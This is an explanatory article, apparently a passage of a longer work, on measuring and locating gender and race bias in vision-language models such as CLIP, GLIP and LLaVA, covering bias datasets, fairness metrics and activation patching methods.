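# Locating and reducing bias inside vision-language models with mechanistic interpretability

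## How vision-language models work and what counts as bias in them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. People use VLMs to search photo collections, caption pictures, screen job applicants and describe a room to someone who cannot see it. In an example from *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a visually impaired user asks an assistant to find the doctor in a picture of a woman and a man. Either could be the doctor, and the model picks the man.

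A single pick like that could be chance, so they asked five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same question about many pairs of images. Each pair showed a perceived man and a perceived woman in the same occupation, so a model with no gender preference would choose each about half the time. In the average occupation, the rates of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped picks differed by 26 to 33 percentage points. When only one of the two people had the job in question, the same models picked correctly 92 to 97% of the time. So the models can recognize who has the job, but perceived gender influences their choice when both people fit.

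These figures show that a model is biased, but not where in the network the bias arises. Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations, to find where the bias arises and change what happens there. Where to look depends on the model's design, especially the stage at which it brings image and text together.

### From picture to answer in three designs

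CLIP is a contrastive model that processes images and texts in separate encoders and compares them only at the last step. Each encoder turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length, so an image and a sentence become points in one shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes an N × N table of similarities between every image and every text. It then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score high and mismatches score low.

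To search for photographs of doctors with CLIP, a user encodes the words "a photo of a doctor", encodes each photograph, and ranks the photographs by their similarity to the words. Bias shows up in this ranking because CLIP doesn't generate text. *VisoGender* (2023), an early benchmark, gave models of this type the gender-neutral phrase "the doctor and their patient" and found that they mostly ranked masculine-presenting people higher. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) similarly ranks face photographs against each of several healthcare job titles, and counts a model as biased for a job if too many of the top photographs show people from one group.

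Text enters earlier in GLIP, an object detector introduced in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), than it does in CLIP. GLIP looks for whatever objects a prompt lists, for instance "person. bicycle. car." Its image encoder produces a vector for each region of the picture, and its text encoder produces one for each word. The score for a region and a word is the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries). CLIP compares whole images with whole captions in a similar way. But GLIP's last few encoding layers also run cross-attention, which lets region vectors take in information from the words and word vectors take in information from the regions. The vector for a region showing a man therefore depends on the words in the prompt even before scoring. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used GLIP to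 study how gender bias travels through a VLM. The bias consisted of false detections. GLIP falsely reported pets and furniture more often in images of women, and vehicles more often in images of men.

A generative VLM answers in text. The standard example, LLaVA (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. To put the image in the same form, LLaVA's vision encoder turns it into a grid of feature vectors Z, and a projector multiplies them by a learned matrix W, so that H = W·Z has the dimensions of word vectors. The rows of H are the visual tokens. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the language model receives the system prompt first, then the visual tokens, then the user's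 question, and generates an answer such as "the one on the left" one token at a time.

In LLaVA-type models, the vision encoder and the projector finish before any component processes the question, so they compute the same visual tokens for "who is the doctor?" as for "what colour is the wall?". Within the language model, each token can draw only on tokens before it. If the image precedes the question, the question therefore cannot change the computation at the image's positions and can only affect what later tokens take from them.

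To train LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained the projector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. They never updated the CLIP encoder, so any association between men and scrubs in its output reached LLaVA intact.

Some models use a more complex connector. *BLIP-2* (2023) introduced the Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors that gather information from the image features and pass on a fixed number of vectors, whatever the image size. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) fed the question into the Q-Former as well. The image encoder still runs without the text, but the visual tokens now vary with the question, unlike in the LLaVA pattern. Newer model series have largely dropped the Q-Former, as *LLaVA Steering* (2024) notes, but researchers still include InstructBLIP in bias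 studies as a contrast.

### The parts that researchers measure

An activation is the vector that a component produces for a given input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same, activations change from one input to the next. Interpretability researchers read and alter them.

The language model, and usually the vision encoder, is a transformer, a stack of layers that repeatedly update one vector per token. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, for example from the visual tokens that cover a white coat to the last word of the question. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into logits, one score for every entry in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that entry more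 likely as the next token. If the man stands on the left, the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right" measures how strongly the model leans toward him before it produces a word.

The residual stream is convenient to study because it is a sum. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that researchers can split it into the contributions of single layers and heads and study what each one encodes.

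### Two meanings of "bias"

Social bias means that a model's output depends on a person's perceived gender, race or age where it should not. The output should depend on gender when, for example, a user asks for the gender of a person in a photograph. Every assistant in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) agreed with human annotators on this task more than 94% of the time. Gender here is "perceived" because the labels record how a person looks to an annotator, nearly always as one of two genders, and not how that person identifies.

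Other researchers use "bias" to mean a model's tendency to answer from memorised knowledge rather than from the image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo, and leading models of the time failed to detect it. The models averaged 17% accuracy on counting tasks like this across seven domains, including animals and chess. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that a familiar setting helps to trigger the memorised answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) uses "language bias" for a related problem, in which the most likely wording overrides the visual evidence.

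Vision-language models do not always favour memory over the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour the strawberry is in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. The correct answer is "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second. On the same set of pictures, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that two models already mostly followed the image.

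The two meanings of bias call for different standards. The stripes in the logo can be counted, so one image is enough to show that the model is wrong. The picture of two doctors has no single right answer, so bias shows up only as a skew across many pictures. A single case can fit both meanings. If a model labels a woman in a surgeon's gown a nurse because its training data showed mostly male surgeons, it has relied on memory over the image and also treated her differently because of her gender.

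### Encoded, used, and causing a biased answer

Researchers need separate evidence to show that a model encodes gender, that it uses this information, and that this use causes a biased answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model encodes an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from activations alone. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) trained a probe on 200 examples with visible gender, and it reached 97% accuracy at layer 4. This is strong evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show that anything later in the network depends on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of text-only language models, showed more generally that a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use, and under some conditions even on meaningless noise.

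Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. The removal has to take out only that information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, with the original removal method, deleting random directions disturbed the model more than deleting the target did in two of three cases. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE.

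A model can use gender without being biased, as when it correctly captions a photograph "a woman on a bicycle". To show that a gender signal inside the model causes bias, researchers need an input for which gender should not affect the answer, and they must show that the answer still changes when the signal changes.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated over 800 images of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations and showed them to four VLMs. When forced to guess "male" or "female", the models called hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of images, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Yet the models had encoded a female association internally. When the researchers compared the visual tokens with lists of male and female words, the tokens for hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed close to the output.

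To test whether Qwen2-VL-7B uses gender information in its visual tokens, researchers subtracted a single gender direction, the average female-word vector minus the average male-word vector, from every visual token at layer 16. The share of nurse images for which the model guessed "female" fell from 65% to 30%. The share fell from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. Each occupation had 20 images. The drop for nurses, from 13 images to 6, is hard to attribute to noise, but the drop for librarians is only two images and could be noise.

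The model therefore uses the direction, but removing it did not necessarily make the answers fairer. If a fair guess about a nurse whose face is not visible is an even split, the answers began 15 points too far toward "female" and ended 20 points too far toward "male". The direction accounts for a good part of the stereotyped "female" answers about nurses. The male default that dominates answers about most other occupations must come from something else, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not identify its exact location.

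A component that changes a model's answer when a researcher overwrites it may do little in an ordinary run. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the activations of whole layers in several generative VLMs, and the answers shifted. But when they estimated how much of the gender effect passes through those layers without any replacement, the figure was close to zero. They conclude that a model can represent gender without using it. Their estimate reduces each layer to a single number and could miss something, but the caution about interventions still applies.

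### Why a behavioural test cannot name the component

A behavioural test records only inputs and outputs, and many internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs. When LLaVA picks the man, its vision encoder may have placed men in scrubs nearer to "doctor" than women in scrubs. Or the encoder may place both equally near, and the language model may link the word "doctor" to men whatever the image shows. Or late layers may discard a balanced signal, much as they appear to do with the hairdressers. These causes call for different repairs, and repairing the language model will do little about a skew that comes from the encoder.

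A prompt's wording can also keep a behavioural test from detecting bias. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked for a plain description of the ambiguous images, three of the four models gave gender-neutral answers in essentially every case, and their gender default appeared only when they were forced to guess. Measurements inside Qwen2-VL showed that when it was given the word "nurse" or "florist" with no image, its female signal grew towards the output instead of collapsing, so the occupation word alone does not cause the collapse.

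Researchers learn more by intervening on a model's activations. In activation patching, they replace an activation from one run, such as the one on the picture of the man, with the matching activation from a run on the picture of the woman, and measure how much the answer changes. In activation steering, they change activations while the model runs to shift its behaviour without changing its weights. Both methods require direct access to activations, so nearly all of this research uses open-weight models.

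## Choosing test images, prompts and a bias score

A researcher who patches activations from a picture of a man into a run on a picture of a woman needs the two pictures to differ in perceived gender and little else. If the man wears a white coat and the woman doesn't, the model's answer may change because of the coat. Two inputs made to differ only in a protected attribute are called a counterfactual pair. Ordinary photographs rarely come in such pairs, so researchers choose between real pictures with uncontrolled differences and controlled pictures that an image model has made or altered.

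### Annotated photographs

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) contains about 32,000 photographs showing 50,000 people. Trained annotators from six countries assigned each person to one of 52 classes, such as nurse, guitarist or gardener, and recorded perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone. CLIP's recognition rate was 12.9 percentage points higher for nurses who looked female than for those who looked male, and 16.4 points higher for gardeners who looked male than for those who looked female.

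*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used 25,416 of these photographs, covering 42 classes. Its CLIP model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of the male doctors. Differences in clothing, equipment and setting between the men and women in the photographs may explain part of the gap. The correct labels are also uncertain, since FACET's annotators could add a second class for someone in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse. If they were unsure more often about women, the labels partly reflect the same stereotype.

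MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects and captions, has the same problem with settings. Weng and colleagues used it to count GLIP's false detections of 66 objects that appear often enough with men or women. If the women in COCO are more often indoors, a detector with no gender associations could still falsely report more sofas in their pictures. COCO's gender labels are also less reliable than FACET's, because researchers have derived them from captions, a method that Gustafson and colleagues call noisy. For a smaller collection, PASCAL-SENTENCE, Weng and colleagues labelled an image as male if any of its five captions contained a word like "man" or "boy", and dropped images whose captions mentioned both genders.

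### Generated and edited pairs

For *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023), Howard, Madasu and colleagues generated sets of matching pictures. They wrote captions such as "a photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations, varying two attributes at a time out of race, gender and physical characteristics. A small change to a caption can also change the room or pose in the generated image. To prevent this, they made all the images in a set share the attention maps that link words to regions of the picture during part of the generation process. They generated 100 candidates per caption, about 5.4 million images in all, and kept 170,832 after filtering.

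Some errors in generated images affect one gender more than the other. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) reports a manual check of 1,200 generated images, of which 90.8% showed the right occupation, gender and race. Annotators could not tell the gender in 5.2%. The generator failed to produce a woman in 2.2% of images and a man in 0.8%. Howard and colleagues found in their own sample that filtering out sets with unclear attributes raised the share of accurate images from 90.8% to 97.5%.

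*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,924 image pairs. For each pair, one model generated a picture and a second model edited it, with an instruction such as "turn her into a male". The paper combines these images with pairs of similar occupations, such as chief executive and executive secretary, where one employs mostly men and the other mostly women according to US labour statistics. This gives 34,581 pairs of questions about 177 occupations.

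Both teams used CLIP to check that the intended gender was visible. The check favours people whose gender CLIP recognizes easily, and many VLMs use a CLIP encoder, so the effect of gender may look stronger in these images than in ordinary pictures. The image generator can also add stereotypes, for instance by dressing male and female nurses differently.

Editing only the face of a real photograph avoids much of this. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with eight photographs for each of six occupations and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders. These 480 images form the FOCUS dataset, and the tests built on it are called REFLECT. Race and gender both came out as intended in 97.9% of images. The edits can still change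 a person's apparent age, expression or hair, and sometimes the collar.

Editing only the face also tests less than changing a person's full gender presentation, because clothing and build stay fixed and their effect on the model isn't measured. The result can be a feminine face on a masculine body. Chen and colleagues checked for that mismatch and report that it doesn't explain their results.

Aligned versions of a photograph make work on activations easier. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used FOCUS to find directions that encode race and gender. They first checked that all versions of a photograph had identical pixel dimensions, which ensures that the model turns each into the same number of visual tokens. A token at a given position then covers the same patch of the scene in every version, so a researcher can swap its activation for the one at the same position in another version.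 They ran their race tests on SocialCounterfactuals to avoid evaluating the result on the same pictures they had used to find the race directions.

### What the labels record

All of these labels record perceived attributes, or what a caption told a generator to draw. GenderBias-VL, SocialCounterfactuals and FOCUS use two genders. FACET has a category for people whose attributes fall outside the binary, but only 95 of its 50,000 people are in it, compared with 33,000 perceived as male and 10,000 as female. Yasser and colleagues left this group out of their statistical tests because they required at least 20 images per group in each class, and no class had that many non-binary people.

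Race labels also differ across datasets, so a finding about race on one dataset can't simply be checked on another. SocialCounterfactuals has six race categories, including Indian, while FOCUS has five and none for Indian. FACET has no race labels because Gustafson and colleagues do not consider race a visually salient category, and they warn against using skin tone as a substitute. FACET does label skin tone, and because lighting affects how skin looks, three annotators rated each person on a ten-step scale.

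### Wording the question

The wording of a question can reveal a person's gender, so Xiao and colleagues wrote three versions of their test. The first asks about "the man's" or "the woman's" occupation and changes the image to match. The second asks about "the person's" occupation, so that gender appears only in the image. The third covers the person with a grey silhouette, so that gender appears only in the text. Researchers tracing visual bias need the neutral wording, because otherwise the language model can get the gender from the text.

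Some models answer multiple-choice questions according to the position of the options. On the test that changes both image and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy changed by 96 percentage points when Xiao and colleagues swapped options A and B, so it was picking the same letter nearly every time. Its bias score was only 1.9%, while InternLM-XComposer2, which was far less sensitive to order, scored 6.3%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. Part of that trend could instead come from weak models that hardly use the image and so have little opportunity to show bias.

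Chen and colleagues controlled for the order of the faces by showing each pair twice with the positions swapped and keeping only the pairs for which the model picked the same face both times. Inconsistent picks and refusals together removed 19.2% of comparisons, and refusals accounted for more of them. Models tended to pick the man when asked who earns more but the woman when asked whom they would feel safer approaching, so one question can't establish that a model "favours men" in general.

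### Scores for detection, classification and ranking

For GLIP's false detections, Weng and colleagues defined a score from the false-positive rate (FPR), which is how often the model reports an object that isn't there:

BIAS_VL = Σ over objects |FPR(object, men) − FPR(object, women)|

The score is a sum, so it grows with the number of objects. On COCO it was 1.434 over 66 objects, or about 2 percentage points per object. On PASCAL-SENTENCE it was 0.763 over 20 objects, which is lower in total but nearly 4 points per object.

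When Weng and colleagues masked the person's pixels, the COCO score fell only to 0.967, so most of it does not depend on seeing the person. The mask's outline may reveal something about gender, and the text prompt may add bias, but much of the remaining score probably comes from the scene.

For a classifier with many possible answers, Yasser and colleagues used Cramér's V. They took all photographs of one true occupation and made a table with a row for each gender and a column for each predicted occupation. If O is the count in a cell and E is the count expected when gender makes no difference, then

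χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (N × (min(G, K) − 1)) )

where N is the number of images, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted classes. V runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 1. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 male doctors "doctor" and 40 "nurse", and does the reverse for 100 female doctors. Every cell has an expected count of 50, so χ² is 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. In the real data V was 0.399 for doctors and 0.450 for nurses. V has no sign, so the table is still needed to see which group loses.

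Ranking calls for a different measure. Howard and colleagues gave CLIP and similar models a neutral phrase such as "a construction worker" and looked at the K highest-ranked images:

Skew@K(group) = log( group's share of the top K / desired share )

MaxSkew@K = the largest Skew@K of any group

If men fill eight of the top ten places and the desired share is half, their skew is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 with natural logarithms. The highest possible skew is log 2, or 0.69, for two groups with equal desired shares, and log 12, or 2.48, for twelve. CLIP averaged 1.02 across the twelve race-gender groups in SocialCounterfactuals and 0.27 on VisoGender, which has two genders. Part of this difference comes from the number of groups alone, though Howard and colleagues take it as evidence that their dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, reveals more skew.

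### Scores for answers and choices

Multiple-choice answers can differ between groups even when their averages agree. Suppose a model puts every woman in the middle salary band, and half the men one band lower and half one band higher. If the bands are equally spaced, the average salaries are the same, although the answers never overlap. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) picks this up by comparing whole distributions:

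JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P, M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of P × log(P/M) over the answers. It is zero only if P and M are the same distribution.

Researchers can set P and Q to the answers for two groups, but Chen and colleagues compared each group with the pooled answers for everyone. In the salary example, with base-2 logarithms and equal numbers of men and women, comparing either group with the pool instead of with the other group lowers the score from 1, the maximum, to 0.31. JSD doesn't show which group gets the higher salaries, so Chen and colleagues report differences in average salary as well.

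Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary answers diverged more on VisBias, a set of uncontrolled photographs, than on FOCUS. The JSD scores were 7.5 for women and 11.7 for men on VisBias, against 4.2 and 4.7 on FOCUS. Answers about education did not follow this pattern for every group, and the score for Black people was higher on FOCUS. The two sets contain different people and photographs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of context, but the results are consistent with context often adding to a measured gap.

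For the question of who in a picture is the doctor, Monteiro Paes and colleagues start from the gap for one occupation o:

Δ(o) = rate of stereotyped answers − rate of counter-stereotyped answers

They then combine the occupations in two ways:

Per-occupation bias = average of |Δ(o)| over occupations

Stereotype gap = Σ (share of examples from o) × Δ(o)

If a test has equal numbers of doctor and nurse questions and a model picks the man 70% of the time for both jobs, its gap for doctors is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Its gap for nurses is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, because picking the man as the nurse goes against the stereotype. The stereotype gap is then ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.4 = 0, even though the model favours men for both jobs. The per-occupation bias ignores the signs of the gaps, so it is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4.

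One of their steering tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B similarly ended with a stereotype gap of 0.1% and a per-occupation bias of 8.7%. The stereotype gap is still useful for showing the direction of the bias. If a model refuses to choose, neither rate rises, so refusals pull both scores toward zero whether or not refusing is the right response.

### Ambiguous and unambiguous pairs

A model that chose people at random would have no bias by these measures but would be useless. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore measured bias on ambiguous pairs, where both people have the occupation in the question, and accuracy on unambiguous pairs, where only one does and random choice would score 50%.

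In the Qwen2.5-VL-7B test, steering cut per-occupation bias from 25.8% to 8.7%, but accuracy on the unambiguous pairs fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. Part of the apparent gain in fairness may come from the model getting worse at recognizing occupations.

### How much bias chance would produce

BIAS_VL, Cramér's V, JSD and per-occupation bias can't go below zero, and random variation pushes all of them up. To measure this effect on BIAS_VL, Weng and colleagues randomly split the COCO images of men into two halves and computed the score between the halves as if they were two genders. They got 0.278 for men and 0.359 when they did the same for women. The score between genders was 1.434, four to five times as high, so chance is a poor explanation for it. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, the score between genders was 0.763, only about twice the same-gender scores of 0.341 and 0.381.

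These splits give a noise floor, which is probably a little too high because each half has fewer images than the full group and smaller samples vary more. The noise floor also doesn't account for confounding. Two random halves of the men's photographs contain similar scenes, but the men's and women's photographs may not, so a score can exceed the noise floor because the scenes differ.

Other scores need the same check against chance. A model that answered ambiguous pairs at random would still have an expected per-occupation bias of about 8% with 100 pairs per occupation, and 2.5% with 1,000. If the test used few pairs, much of the 8.7% left after steering could be noise. Chance also raises MaxSkew. When twelve images are drawn at random from a large pool with twelve equal groups, some group nearly always appears at least twice, and MaxSkew averages about 1.0. CLIP's 1.02 on SocialCounterfactuals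 is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. A preference for the same group across many occupations would be stronger evidence.

### Why patching studies use logit differences

The scores above describe a model's behaviour over many images. To measure what one component does on one pair of images, patching studies usually use the difference between two logits, such as "left" minus "right", because probabilities saturate. If "left" and "right" are the only possible answers and d is the logit difference, the probability of "left" is

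P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose replacing a component's activation lowers d by 2. If d falls from 1 to −1, the probability of "left" drops from 73% to 27%. If d falls from 6 to 4, it drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%. The change in d is the same in both cases, but the probability barely changes in the second. A search for biased components that relied on probabilities could therefore miss those that affect d when the model is most confident.

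A researcher can also divide the logit difference among layers and heads, because the logits are a linear function of the residual stream apart from a final rescaling step. Taking a difference also cancels any change that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a general shift toward one-word replies.

This score can change without any effect a user would notice. A fall from 6 to 4, for example, still leaves the model choosing "left" nearly every time. A component found this way is therefore only a candidate until the researcher shows that changing it alters the model's choices.

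## How activation patching and causal tracing are carried out

Suppose a generative VLM is given a photograph of a man in scrubs with the question "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?", and then the same question with the photograph edited to show a woman's face. The logit for "doctor" minus the logit for "nurse" is 2.0 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, so changing only the face lowers the difference by 1.5. Researchers use activation patching to find which components transmit the effect of the face to the answer.

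### The procedure

In this example, the man's photograph is the original input and the woman's is the changed input. A researcher then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and save the activations.
2. Run the model on the changed input and record the logit difference.
3. Run the changed input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved in step 1.
4. Let the later layers finish the run, so that they respond to the copied activation.
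5. Compare the new logit difference with those of the two unpatched runs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other components, such as each layer, token position or attention head.

If the patched run gives a logit difference of 1.4, the component restores 60% of the effect:

Recovered share = (patched − changed) / (original − changed) = (1.4 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.6

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales its results in this way, so that 0 means the copied activation changed nothing and 1 means it restored the whole difference between the two unpatched runs. The share can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. It becomes erratic when the unpatched runs barely differ, because the difference between them is the denominator.

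The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that damages the model tends to pull the two answers' logits together. If the changed run favours "nurse", this looks like a partial recovery of "doctor". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise looking at each answer's logit separately.

They also advise starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at each layer, before moving to single heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads in its language model, so testing them all takes 1,024 patched runs per pair of pictures. Attribution patching is faster. It estimates every component's effect from a few runs by multiplying the difference between the two saved activations by the gradient of the logit difference, but the estimate can be wrong where the network responds non-linearly.

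### Total, direct and indirect effects

The numbers in the scrubs example correspond to quantities from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing a cause's effect among the routes it takes. A drug, for instance, may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator. In a network, the mediator is a component. If d stands for the logit difference of a run, then

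Total effect = d(original) − d(changed)

Indirect effect = d(changed, component copied from original) − d(changed)

Direct effect = d(original, component copied from changed) − d(changed)

The total effect here is 1.5 and the indirect effect is 0.9. To measure the direct effect, the researcher shows the model the man's photograph but holds the component at its value for the woman's. If that run gives 1.1, the direct effect is 0.6. The direct and indirect effects then add up to the total, as they always do in a linear system, but in a neural network they may not.

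Activation patching measures indirect effects. In causal tracing, the researcher corrupts the input, often with random noise, and then restores components one at a time. Some researchers use "causal tracing" for every kind of patching, so Heimersheim and Nanda avoid the name.

### The first study of gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which studied gender bias in GPT-2, a text-only model. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured each effect as a proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (one entry of an activation vector), they kept "nurse"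 in the prompt and gave that neuron the value it takes for "man".

Over 2,873 prompts of this kind, the average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112. It was 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Another test used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model had to continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". The effect was similarly concentrated in a few attention heads. Changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

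The effects of single neurons in the "nurse" test added up to 4.0, while all neurons together had an effect of 112. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Much of the gap may come from their use of ratios, because many small factors multiply to a large one. On a logarithmic scale, 112 is only about 4.7. Logit differences are already logarithmic, so they avoid this problem.

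The design also does not separate bias from ordinary grammar. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal odds after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12, because "he" should be more likely than "she" after "man". A neuron with a large indirect effect therefore carries information about gender, but not necessarily a stereotype. Questions whose answers should not depend on gender avoid this ambiguity.

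### Noise or a matched picture

Noise is convenient because it needs no second picture. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* to build the first causal tracing tool for a VLM. In BLIP, the model they studied, a question encoder takes in the image through cross-attention and a decoder produces a short answer. They multiplied the vectors of all 577 image patches by random noise, which spoiled BLIP's answers, and then restored one token's vector at one layer at a time.

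Palit and colleagues traced 200 questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP answered 80% of such questions correctly. Restoring a vector helped mainly in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three of the decoder's 12. The researchers suggest that BLIP may not use the image until late in its processing, or that its last layers may override weaker contributions from earlier ones.

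A later experiment suggests that the middle layers matter too, not only the late ones. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) replaced the noise with pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. They gave BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B a choice of two answers and restored activations as before. The middle MLP layers had large effects with these pairs, whereas noise again pointed only to the last layers. Pairs made with an image generator gave much the same pattern in BLIP.

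This disagreement doesn't show which method is right. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the pairs partly because earlier studies had found middle layers important, but those studies could be wrong about these models. Zhang and Nanda provide more direct evidence against adding noise, from the text-only model GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads copy that name to the output. On ordinary sentences, these heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name from John to Mary, the heads worked as usual and attended more to John, the new correct answer. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention, putting 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

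Restoring the earlier heads that guide this copying recovered the full logit difference after the name swap, but only 49% of it after the noise. The noise had disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information. Researchers can check for such damage by comparing attention patterns between the changed run and ordinary runs, and by repeating the trace with a matched input.

Ablation raises a similar concern. Instead of copying from a second run, the researcher overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records the objection that both values can be too far from any activation the network produces. Ablation is also less specific than patching. If a head helps the model answer in English, zeroing it may disrupt the answer about the doctor too. Copying from a matched picture leaves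 such functions intact, because the model uses them equally in both runs.

Which components patching can find depends on how the two inputs differ. In the sentence about Mary, changing only the repeated name revealed one of the three copying heads, while changing the other mentions of the names revealed all three with almost every technique. Similarly, if two pictures differ only in the face, patching can find components that respond to gender but not those that recognize scrubs, even if the answer depends on both.

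A large effect also doesn't show what a component does. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for heads with large effects in all three of their datasets (objects, object states, and facial expressions). One such head in BLIP linked a word like "puppy" to the part of the picture showing the puppy. In LLaVA, the seven heads that mattered for changes to both image and text mostly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract a lot of it. Heads with such general functions could also show up in a test of gender bias, so it is worth measuring their effects on pairs unrelated to gender.

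### Restoring and disrupting

In the scrubs example, the researcher restores the original answer by copying a component's activations from the original run into the changed one. This tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back. Copying in the opposite direction disrupts the original answer and tests whether the component is necessary to keep it.

Restoring a head and disrupting it can give different results. Suppose two heads both carry information about the face, and either is enough to produce the lean toward "doctor". Restoring either head brings the lean back, but disrupting one does nothing because the other still works. If a later component instead responds only when both heads signal a man, disrupting either head removes the lean, but restoring just one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one test will miss both heads in one of these cases.

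The direct effect is measured in the same run as the disrupting test. In the example, disruption lowers the logit difference from 2.0 to 1.1. This drop of 0.9 equals the total effect minus the direct effect. The restoring test also gave 0.9. The two tests give the same result whenever the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so different results suggest that the component interacts with others.

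Some networks also contain backup components, which become active when another component fails. When researchers disable one of the heads that copy "Mary", another head starts copying it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference might then appear to add only 0.3. To detect this, a researcher can disable the head together with its likely backups and check whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The researcher can also compare the head's measured effect with its direct contribution to the logits in an unpatched run.

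### How much to copy at once

Patching a single token may show only a small effect because other tokens carry the same information. A face, for instance, usually covers several visual tokens. If the researcher instead copies the residual stream at every token position in one layer, the later layers receive nothing from the changed run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this recovers exactly 100% of the effect at any layer if the two inputs have the same length and each layer depends only on the output of the one before, so full recovery is not evidence that the layer is special.

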